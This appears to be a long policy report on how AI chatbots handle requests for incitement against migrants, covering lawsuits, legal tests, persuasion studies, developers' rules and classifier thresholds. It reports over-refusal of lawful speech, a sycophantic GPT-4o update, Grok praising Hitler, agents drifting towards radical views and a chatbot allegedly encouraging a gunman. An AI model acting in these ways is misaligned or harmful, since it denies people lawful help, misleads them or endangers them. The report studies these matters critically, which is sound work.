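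Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley anticipated much of this difficulty in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They examined American law on defamation, speech integral to crime, and wrongful death, and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates, but they still opposed blanket immunity for AI. They also found that liability often depends on technical details of the system, and warned courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

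A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow responds that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The case was still at an early stage in July 2026.

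Pressure on developers is growing. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) calls on American courts to hold the companies responsible. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), though many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta and are not about incitement.

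### Intent

There are three plausible ways to handle an intent requirement when a model writes the words. The model could infer the user's purpose, a court could examine the developer's state of mind, or the requirement could be dropped.

A model can infer a harmful purpose from what a user says more reliably than it can infer a harmless one. If a user writes "make it angrier, I want them at the hostel by nine", that is strong evidence of harmful intent, because people rarely invent a reason that makes a refusal more likely. A claim that the post is for a class on propaganda is less reliable, because an agitator can say the same. Most users give no reason, and if a model demanded one, they would soon learn which reasons work.

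Long conversations provide more evidence. Orlando Weekly reports that the man charged with the Florida State shooting, who has pleaded not guilty, exchanged some 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over thirteen months, the last of them minutes before the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the suit alleges that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone to "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". OpenAI answers that it could not have known, which is a claim about what anyone could have inferred at the time. Anyone who reads the messages now knows that an attack followed, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they may have been.

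The developer's state of mind is more promising as a basis for a lawsuit than for a refusal rule. A developer rarely wants anyone to attack a hostel, but it may be reckless. A company fits the *Counterman* definition of recklessness if its own tests show the model writing calls to violence and it releases the model unchanged. *Garcia* suggests how plaintiffs would argue this. Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Goldman recounts that Conway thought this allegation could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Goldman replied that she had not yet heard what anyone did to fix the problem. A company may conclude that it is safer not to write such warnings down.

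Recklessness isn't enough for incitement under either *Brandenburg* or the Rabat test. Applying a recklessness standard to individual AI requests would also push companies to refuse anything doubtful. Developers lose little by refusing because, unlike speakers who fear prosecution, they are weighing their liability against someone else's wish to speak. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for judging a company that released a model with no safeguards.

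Susan Benesch's dangerous speech framework leaves out the speaker's intent, which suits a model because people disagree about whether models have mental states. A refusal also punishes nobody, so it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. But without intent, something else has to protect lawful speech, such as an accurate report of a murder committed by a migrant. The best replacement is probably the purpose the text would serve if the user published it as written. The murder report would inform readers, whereas the call to go to the hostel would urge them to attack, whatever the user privately hopes. A villain's speech in a novel also urges violence, so the model would have to consider the surrounding story.

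A prosecutor would also have to find a person behind the machine who had genocidal intent. Anand explains in *Of Code and Consequence* that the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, because the states that negotiated its statute rejected a French-led proposal to include companies. Anand considers the level of human control one of the most critical factors in deciding who is culpable, and suggests that the law may eventually have to distinguish between kinds of AI as it does between minors and adults.

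That grading is speculative, and the most likely case can be decided without it. A propagandist who has a model draft calls for extermination and then broadcasts them has the intent and has made the appeal, even if the model chose every word. The hard case is an automated system that produces such calls without anyone intending it. A private chat with one user would fall outside this crime anyway, because the incitement has to be public.

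### Content and form

The wording is the only legal factor that a model can examine at least as well as a court, because the model chooses the words. It can also change them, whereas a judge has to convict or acquit a speaker for the text as it stands. If a user asks for an opinion piece demanding deportations, the model can make the argument without calling anyone vermin, so the user gets the lawful part of what they may have wanted.

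A model has no control over its text once the user copies it. The user can add the address of a target, such as a hostel, or request three harmless paragraphs in separate chats and join them. Meaning also depends on the audience, as it did in the Rwanda media case, and a model has no witnesses to explain slang that is only a month old.

### Extent

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, applied the Rabat factors to chatbots and concluded that restrictions on hate speech should be looser for chatbots than for social media. A chatbot generally gives a text only to the person who requested it, while a social network shows posts to people who never asked for them. They think this makes wide dissemination and harm "more remote", and they don't think the other factors change as obviously. They would therefore apply most limits on hate speech, if any are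 necessary, when someone publishes the text. Yet the policies of the six chatbots they studied seemed even stricter than those of social networks.

This argument works well for the explanation of why the town hates the migrants, and for the opinion piece, since a platform can watch how a post spreads. But it assumes that a chatbot gives people only what they ask for and that someone checks the text when it is published.

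Both assumptions can fail when software publishes directly. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users publicly on the social network X, where it praised Hitler in July 2025. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use it to text with members of the public. Moderators may never see private messages of this kind. OpenAI began rolling out a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT in October 2026.

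Agents may also drift towards positions that no user requested. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), researchers had one chatbot act as an influencer and try to persuade another. The target became more hostile to the opposing group, more supportive of violent protest and more willing to go to war. These were stated attitudes, not actions, but an agent with the same tendencies and its own account could publish them.

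A second objection is that, although each exchange with a chatbot is private, many users may ask the same question and get much the same answer. If one in 100,000 of 500 million users asked whether the migrants were planning an attack, and the chatbot wrongly said yes, 5,000 people would hear the rumour from a source they trust. The developer can detect this repetition by looking across conversations, but the model can't observe it from inside one.

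Long private chats raise the opposite problem, because the audience is one person but the contact may go on for months. The Florida lawsuit alleges that the conversations "emboldened and encouraged" the gunman. The Rabat experts included frequency under extent, but most of their list concerns how widely a speaker spreads a message, and by that measure a chat with one man has very little extent.

The case for leaving limits to the publisher is therefore strongest when a person will read the text and then post it on a moderated platform. In other settings, a model needs clues about how widely the text will spread. The most useful are whether the model has access to a posting tool and how many versions the user wants. Someone who asks for 500 differently worded calls to attack the hostel probably plans to send them to many people.

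### Likelihood and imminence

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model's incitement leads people to commit violence. The closest evidence comes from experiments on political persuasion, nearly all of which measure attitudes or easy, lawful acts.

The largest study is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points compared with people who had no persuasive chat. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

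The same researchers compared the persuasive effect of conversations with that of a 200-word written message. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points. This lower figure applies better to a ghostwritten post, but it may still be too high for ordinary readers because the participants were paid to pay attention.

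Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage over debaters vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, so it seems to come from the number of claims the AI makes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about elections but less so about incitement, because a mob can turn violent within an evening.

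Attitudes may be the wrong thing to measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on attitudes was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

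This last result is the most troubling for incitement, because a call to attack the hostel is addressed to people who already hate its residents. But signing a petition is very different from committing arson, since signing is lawful, takes a minute and carries almost no risk.

Costello and colleagues measured support for political violence in a second experiment, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Support averaged 12.1 out of 100 among people whose conspiracy theories the chatbot had argued against, and 12.0 among those who had chatted about something unrelated. Support this low had little room to fall. The chatbot was also used to calm people down, so the result doesn't show whether one could stir them up.

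A model can't determine from these averages how likely a particular post is to cause an attack. A shift of several points across thousands of people could occur with no additional violence, or with one additional arsonist. A court considers the likely effect on a particular audience at a particular time.

Refusing to write "burn it down tonight" prevents very little, because anyone can type that sentence without help. A refusal probably prevents more when the user wants hundreds of versions or a fluent translation, or when he is the audience and the conversation is pushing him towards violence.

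Imminence is a little easier to judge, because a model can recognise words such as "tonight" and a named address. But the model writes the draft before the user has decided whether to post it. On the strict American reading in *Hess*, hardly any request for a draft would meet the imminence requirement, and a model that followed it literally would write the call to attack the hostel. A workable substitute is to check whether the text itself calls for prompt action at a particular place. When the user is describing his own plans, the model may have better evidence of imminence than anyone else.

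### Sorting the factors

The table sorts the factors for the commonest case, in which a user asks for a text and may publish it.

| Factor | Result | What a model can use | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and form | Transfers | The request and its own draft | Later edits; how a particular audience reads coded language |
| Context | Needs a substitute | Search results; a warning from the developer | Local tension that nobody has reported |
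| Intent | Needs a substitute | Any stated purpose; whether the text urges action | What a silent or dishonest user wants |
| Extent | Needs a substitute | Posting tools; the number of versions requested | The eventual audience |
| Speaker | Cannot be observed | Unverified claims by the user or the deploying company | The standing of the person or account that posts |
| Likelihood and imminence | Cannot be observed, apart from dates and places in the text | Named times, places and targets | Whether anyone will act, and how soon |

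If a refusal rule required proof of all six factors, as the Rabat test does for a crime, a model could almost never refuse, because it cannot establish the speaker's standing or the likelihood of harm. Assuming the worst about the missing factors would be just as bad, because the model would have to treat every insulting post as though an influential speaker were about to read it to a violent crowd.

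## What do AI developers' own rules say?

AI developers have rules that cover the four hostel requests, but few of those rules resemble a legal test for incitement. Most usage policies bar customers from producing certain kinds of content, such as hate or violence. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how their models should behave, and these give some weight to the likely harm and the user's purpose.

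### The usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibits using the company's products for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". The call to attack the hostel plainly breaks the first rule. The mocking post is harder to classify, because the policy has no general ban on hate speech and lists no protected characteristics. Whoever applies the policy would have to decide whether mocking a whole group counts as harassment.

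The opinion piece demanding deportations breaks neither rule. But the policy also prohibits "political campaigning" and lobbying, so a campaigner who wanted the piece for an election leaflet could break the policy even if the wording were mild. Courts usually give campaign speech their strongest protection.

OpenAI considers more than the text of a single request when it enforces these rules. Its *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse users' content and behaviour for signs of a violation. The company says it revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence. Intent therefore matters in enforcement, although the written rule on violence doesn't mention it.

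Anthropic bans inciting or promoting violent extremism and hateful behaviour. This wording is closer to legal language, but "promote" is much broader than "incite", and content can break the rule even if nobody is likely to act on it.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the policies of other developers in May and June 2025. Google told users not to engage in "violent, hateful, or harmful activities", but said it might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. Mistral, a French developer, prohibited promoting hate or discrimination on eight listed grounds, from race to caste. Meta gave some detail about the kinds of hateful content it banned. Elon Musk's company xAI had no hate speech rule, and warned users in its terms that some features might produce "coarse language, crude humor, sexual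 situations, or violence".

Usage policies are written for customers, but they also influence what a model learns. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers frequently remove material related to prohibited requests from their training data. Many also use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to avoid violations. If a policy bans "hateful" content without defining it, the company must either define the term in its instructions to raters or let them decide what it means. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose those criteria.

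Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to social media posts, contains a rule closer to *Brandenburg* than any of these. The rule prohibits attacks on ideas or institutions associated with a protected characteristic if they are "likely to contribute to imminent physical harm" or intimidation. Meta says it needs additional information or context to enforce this rule, and a chatbot drafting the same text would usually lack it.

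### Two audits of the policies

The Future of Free Speech has audited developers' policies twice, using international human rights law as its benchmark. To judge whether a hate speech rule was clear enough, the researchers used four questions that David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, had recommended to internet companies in 2019:

- Which people or groups does the rule protect?
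- What harm is the reason for the restriction?
- Which kinds of hateful content does the rule cover?
- Does it exempt any users, such as journalists reporting on hate speech?

For the first audit, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the policies of AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI on January 8, 2024. All six companies failed on all four questions. Anthropic and Cohere named some characteristics, but Anthropic added "any other identifying trait" and Cohere began its list with "characteristics like", so users couldn't tell where protection ended. The researchers noted that both lists went well beyond the race, nationality, ethnicity and religion covered by the relevant treaties. Kaye had asked companies to explain such differences in advance, and neither company had.

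The October 2025 audit covered eight companies and found some improvement. The researchers credited only Mistral with listing protected groups precisely, and this was lenient, because its separate terms of service contained another list ending in "etc." They also credited Anthropic, Meta and Mistral with describing the kinds of hate they prohibited. No company gave a specific reason for the restriction or exempted journalists, and the researchers considered Google's exceptions too vague to count.

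None of the seven companies with a hate speech policy stated which legitimate aim its policy served. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for considering whether their restrictions were necessary, but the credit was for work on reducing needless refusals, which they had described elsewhere.

The criticism of the wording is convincing, and anyone can check it against the policies. The scores are less useful. xAI, which has no rules on hate speech or disinformation, scored 11 out of 16 for its terms and policies, the highest of the eight, while Mistral scored 4 despite its precise list. The scores may be a fair measure of how permissive a company is, but they are weak evidence of whether users can understand its rules. The clarity test also left out behaviour documents such as the Model Spec, which contain much of the detail missing from usage policies.

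A clearer policy doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. In 2024, Inflection's policy was more specific than most, mentioning "slurs or dehumanizing language", but its chatbot refused 54 percent of the researchers' lawful prompts.

Since the second audit, OpenAI has added a reason for its ban on violence. *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, prefaces the ban with "Everyone has a right to safety and security", and the 2026 version keeps both. Protecting other people's rights is one of the aims that the Covenant accepts, so this partly meets the auditors' objection. But in the 2026 version the same sentence also introduces bans on real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing, so it hardly explains where the limits on speech should fall.

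OpenAI can also approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. This partly answers Kaye's question about exemptions, but OpenAI's example is national security and law enforcement, not journalism. Anthropic's list of protected characteristics now includes caste and disability, which were missing from the wording quoted in the 2025 audit, but it still consists of examples.

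### Instructions for the model

Behaviour documents address refusals more directly. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to follow instructions unless they fall into "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". Its red lines include a ban on facilitating acts of violence, genocide, terrorism or persecution. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in the October 2026 revision.

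The red lines cover the call to attack the hostel but not the mocking post. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed the February 2025 edition's separate rules on extremist agendas and hateful content. The rule on hateful content applied to slurs, dehumanising stereotypes and similar material if its sole purpose was to demean a protected group. A model could still analyse or translate such material. Under this rule, the model would decline to write the mocking post but could quote the same insults when explaining why the migrants are hated. The rule substituted the text's purpose for the user's unknown intent.

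The 2026 revision gives more weight to circumstances. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what the user intends. If a user has spent a week describing a plan to drive migrants out, the model should therefore interpret an ambiguous request for a leaflet differently than it would the same request from a stranger.

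林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that, under the revision, models should be objective by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. The model shouldn't choose a side by guessing what the user would like. A request for an opinion piece arguing for deportations is explicit, so the default of objectivity is no reason to refuse it.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness for incitement, because hardly anyone disputes how a model should respond to the call for an attack. A model needs examples for harder cases, such as the mocking post and a bitterly worded opinion piece.

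Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to a legal test. It has a few absolute prohibitions, on matters such as weapons of mass destruction, but incitement isn't one of them. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the possible harm against benefits such as education, creative expression and political freedom. The considerations include:

- how probable the harm is, given the plausible reasons for the request;
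- how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect;
- how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available;
- whether Claude would contribute to the harm directly or only as a distant cause;
- whether the conversation contains signs of harmful intent.

Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some requests because they are so dangerous, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can answer others that are harmless enough, even if most senders have bad motives.

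This approach makes the request to explain the town's hatred easy to answer, because most of the people sending it are probably students, reporters or worried residents, and an agitator would learn little that he couldn't easily hear elsewhere. People asking for the mocking post are more likely to want to publish it, and the benefit of writing it is small. A novelist might ask for a call to attack, as might an arsonist, but Claude can help the novelist by writing a scene in which a character gives the speech and no real address appears.

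The Rabat test concerns one speaker, whereas this exercise concerns a population of possible speakers. This removes the need to identify the speaker, but it requires estimates of how many people would misuse a text and how much harm would result. Suppose that 10,000 people request a text, 100 of them plan to misuse it, and having it raises each of those 100 people's chance of causing an attack by one in 10,000. The expected number of additional attacks is 0.01. Nobody knows the real figures, and research on political persuasion doesn't supply them.

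Weighing severity against probability also has the weakness of the *Dennis* test, since a model could refuse to write an angry essay because of a very small chance that it would lead to a massacre. Anthropic tries to prevent this by warning Claude against refusing requests over unlikely harms or assuming bad intent on thin evidence. A mistaken refusal is much less serious than the prison sentences in *Dennis*.

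The constitution's concern with how many people a harm would affect is different from the Rabat factor of extent, which includes the size of the speech's audience. A message to only three armed men could lead to dozens of deaths.

The table shows which legal factors each document uses for hate, extremism or violence. The Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI rows describe the policies of mid-2025.

| Document | Context | Speaker | Intent | Content and form | Extent | Likelihood and imminence |
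|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | No | Only for approved exceptions | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Model Spec, October 2026 | Yes | Partly, through what the model remembers about a user | Yes, inferred from context | Yes | No general rule | Foreseeable consequences |
| Anthropic usage policy | No | No | Partly, through "incite" and "promote" | Yes | No | No |
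| Anthropic constitution, January 2026 | Yes | Replaced by the likely range of users | Likely purposes and signs in the conversation | Yes | Number of people harmed, not audience size | Probability, without a requirement of imminence |
| Google | Partly, through exceptions | No | No | Yes | No | Harm weighed against benefit in exceptions |
| Meta (AI policy) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
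| xAI | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule |

A model may apply a factor poorly even when its developer's rules include it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. For example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged.

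### Safe completions

Most of these rules help decide whether a model should answer. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that focuses on what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan and colleagues, describes the method.

Under the older approach, a model learned to comply fully with requests it classified as acceptable and to refuse those it classified as harmful. This worked badly for requests with both innocent and dangerous uses. The model could give dangerously detailed answers to requests that sounded innocent, and it refused suspicious-sounding ones even if a general answer would have been harmless.

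Safe-completion training scores the model's output. It penalises responses that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more severe breaches, and rewards safe responses according to how helpful they are. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining what the model won't do and offering a useful alternative. A flat refusal is safe but receives little reward for helpfulness, so the training encourages the model to fulfil the part of the request that it can.

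The method suits practical instructions, since a model can explain how fireworks burn without giving the quantities for a bomb. It also suits the opinion piece, whose argument doesn't depend on insults. It is less useful for the call to attack the hostel, because violence is the whole point of that request. A safe version would be a different text, perhaps a notice for a peaceful protest.

A grader might find that alternative helpful while the person who made the request sees it as a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but accepted one that did the task and added counterarguments. An audit that searched only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss the substitution. The user may also miss it if the model softens an article without saying what it left out.

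Scoring the output also does not remove the need for a good policy. If the policy treats all harsh criticism of migrants as hateful, the model will still learn to avoid such criticism, though it will do so more politely.

### Why companies may be stricter than the law

Companies have a reasonable case for refusing some lawful speech. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who want fewer restrictions, accept that human rights law does not directly require developers to produce all the speech it protects, and that companies have their own freedom of expression and legitimate business interests. Similarly, a magazine can reject a lawful but contemptuous article without proving that it would lead to violence.

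OpenAI is open about its commercial interest. One goal of its 2025 Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The mocking post could damage OpenAI if a screenshot circulated under ChatGPT's name, even if nobody attacked the hostel. The company also has business customers who don't want their products to write such posts.

Broad wording has practical advantages too. A closed list of banned phrases would soon be out of date, and people would learn to evade it. A standard such as "hateful behaviour" can cover a new slur and still allow a historian to quote an old one. Legislatures use broad standards for similar reasons, but courts publish decisions that explain them, while AI companies publish little that is comparable.

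The main objection is that a handful of developers have far more influence than a magazine. In 2024, all the chatbots in the audit had restrictive speech policies, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argued that this left ordinary users with few alternatives. The argument is weaker now that xAI and the makers of open-weight models offer other choices. OpenAI similarly says that businesses building on its models will be "less competitive in an open market" if their rules are overly restrictive. Still, users can only switch because of a model's restrictions if they notice what it leaves out.

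A company can be stricter than the law without being vague. OpenAI could publish a rule that ChatGPT will never write the mocking post, include an example, and keep all the commercial benefits of refusing. Some vagueness is useful for unforeseen cases, but a company can still name the groups it protects and give its reasons.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama warn that governments can more easily pressure a company informally if it has no clear rule to point to. For example, an official who wanted ChatGPT to stop writing opinion pieces against the government's migration policy could call them harmful, and a company that had never defined "harmful" would have trouble explaining why they weren't.

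## How do content classifiers draw the line?

A developer with a careful policy on hateful speech can still block the wrong requests, because content classifiers do much of the blocking, and they usually score text against fixed categories.

### From category to block

To build a conventional classifier, developers first write a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content they want to detect. People then label thousands of examples as inside or outside each category, and the classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier built this way "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labels. If the labellers mark nearly every text containing a certain slur as hate, the classifier will probably learn to flag the slur, whatever the policy says about quotation.

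The labellers need a definition too. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe the temptation to skip defining a concept, let crowdworkers follow their own understanding of it, and treat the resulting classifier as the definition. But good definitions are hard to write. They gave an expert three structured definitions of "hate-based rhetoric", two written by AI and one adapted from published research, and the expert rated all three 1 out of 5 for clarity. This is only one person's opinion, though the expert had spent about 15 hours on the task.

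A trained classifier gives each new text a score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the company's moderation model is based on GPT-4o. The model returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe". According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the score is the probability of the first token (the first piece of text in the answer), and developers can apply a threshold to it.

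In the last step, the business decides how to act on the score. It can block a high-scoring text, send it to a human reviewer, or look into the account that keeps producing such texts. OpenAI advises its customers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself trigger a flag. Blocking can also come too late. If a product displays a model's answer word by word, OpenAI's scores arrive only once the answer is complete, so the user may already have read the call to attack the hostel.

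A developer can check the user's prompt, the model's output or both. Checking prompts catches a bad request early, while checking outputs gives the model a chance to answer it harmlessly. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that in some of the company's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering outputs did, but also raised refusals more.

### What the categories cover

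OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma have no separate category for incitement. They split it among categories for hate, threats and violent crime, which also cover much speech that no court would call incitement.

OpenAI defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on the basis of eight characteristics, from race to caste, so an insult and a call to action can fall in the same category. A narrower category, "hate/threatening", covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group. It is the closest of the 13 categories to incitement, but it would also cover a statement that merely wishes migrants dead. The "violence" category covers depictions of violence, so it includes a news report of an attack on a migrant hostel but not an implied call for one, such as "you all know what to do tonight".

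Llama Guard 4 follows a hazard list from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the list, under which a model may describe violent crimes but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. "Encourage" is close to incitement, "enable" covers practical help, and "endorse" covers praise for an attack that has already happened. The list defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people for their sensitive personal characteristics. It allows demeaning them for their profession, politics or criminal history, so an agitator could write "criminals" and rely on readers to think of the people in the hostel.

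ShieldGemma has a single hate-speech policy that covers racial slurs, the promotion of discrimination, and calls to violence against protected groups. Because it mentions discrimination, it is closer to Article 20(2) of the Covenant than the other two are.

The table applies these definitions to the four hostel texts.

| System | Explanation of the hatred | Opinion piece on deportation | Mocking post | Call to attack |
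|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | Allowed, unless quoted insults count as expressing hate | Unclear; might "promote" hate based on nationality | Hate | Hate/threatening |
| MLCommons list and Llama Guard 4 | Allowed as description | Allowed if it demeans nobody | Hate | Violent crimes |
| ShieldGemma | Probably allowed | Unclear; might promote discrimination | Hate speech | Hate speech |

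Small changes in how a category is worded can change what a classifier flags. Developers can replace Llama Guard's category descriptions with their own, and the sample text in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* is broader than the definitions on the Llama Guard 4 model card. Its violent crime category covers content that "excuses" such crime, and its hate category covers anything that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". An explanation of why the town hates the migrants has to repeat the stereotypes, and labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it perpetuates them.

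The MLCommons guidance for labellers includes exceptions similar to those in law. It allows fictional characters to encourage crimes, though the model itself may not, and it allows hateful views to appear for educational purposes. It also tells labellers to assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous. The definitions on Meta's model card leave these exceptions out, so a developer can't tell from them whether Llama Guard learned the exceptions from its labelled examples.

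The categories also differ from the Rabat test in that they are not meant to measure how likely harm is. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish a hazard, a possible source of harm, from a risk, which includes how likely and how severe the harm would be. Ghosh and colleagues state that the MLCommons taxonomy covers hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A call to attack the hostel is therefore the same hazard whether a crowd is standing outside or the building has been empty for years, but the likelihood factor in the Rabat test depends on that difference.

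Published accuracy figures suggest that threats are harder to detect than violence in general. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results from September 2024 as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.875 for violence, 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores are only loosely comparable, because rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when the classifier separates violations from other text equally well.

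Other classifiers make different trade-offs. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) tested several on hate speech. ShieldGemma found 98 percent of the violations, but about a third of its flags were wrong. Llama Guard 3 was wrong in 12 percent of its flags, but it missed 36 percent of the violations. These results partly reflect different definitions of hate speech, since the researchers judged the classifiers by their own policies. On Ethos, a public set of labelled comments, the two models' overall scores were almost the same.

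### Where to set the threshold

A threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a text violates the policy, C_FP the cost of a wrong block (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of a missed violation (a false negative). Blocking is a mistake only if the text is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting the text through is a mistake only if it is a violation, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

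*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a violation is as bad as wrongly blocking acceptable text, the developer should block text when the classifier's estimated probability of a violation is above 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, and to 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad.

Most calls to violence lead to nothing, so C_FN should be the average harm from failing to catch one. It is easy to overstate C_FN by using the harm from an arson attack instead. If one missed call to violence in 10,000 led to an attack, the attack would add one ten-thousandth of its harm to C_FN.

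Some of the legal factors could also help set the threshold under this rule. A riot in progress or an influential speaker raises the expected harm from failing to flag harmful content, which justifies a lower threshold for the same words. A developer that applies one threshold per category to everybody is in effect assuming that the speaker and circumstances are average.

The formula works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80 percent of texts scoring 0.8 are violations. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, which is not quite the same, and warns that rules based on them may need recalibrating when it upgrades the underlying model. If a business keeps its threshold at 0.4 after an upgrade, its policy may become stricter or looser.

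### Why most blocks can be wrong

Calls to violence are probably a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot to write, which makes even an accurate classifier unreliable. Suppose 100 requests in a million are violations, and a classifier detects 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the acceptable requests. It would flag 95 violations and about 10,000 acceptable requests, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged requests would be violations.

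| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests is a violation. By the threshold rule, blocking everything the classifier flags makes sense only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a wrong block (9,999 divided by 95). That many wrong blocks may be justified to stop calls to attack a named building, but would be hard to justify for mocking posts. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for right and wrong blocks to be roughly equal.

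Actual classifiers can do worse than this imaginary one. On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 detected 69 percent of violations with a false alarm rate of 11 percent, averaged over 13 categories. At those rates, it would catch 69 of the 100 violations and wrongly block 109,989 requests. The true number of wrong blocks would almost certainly be lower, because safety tests tend to contain harder material than ordinary traffic, which is full of recipes and spreadsheet formulas that no classifier would mistake for hate. But reporters, historians and campaigners send a disproportionate share of the acceptable requests that resemble violations, so the wrong blocks would mainly affect them.

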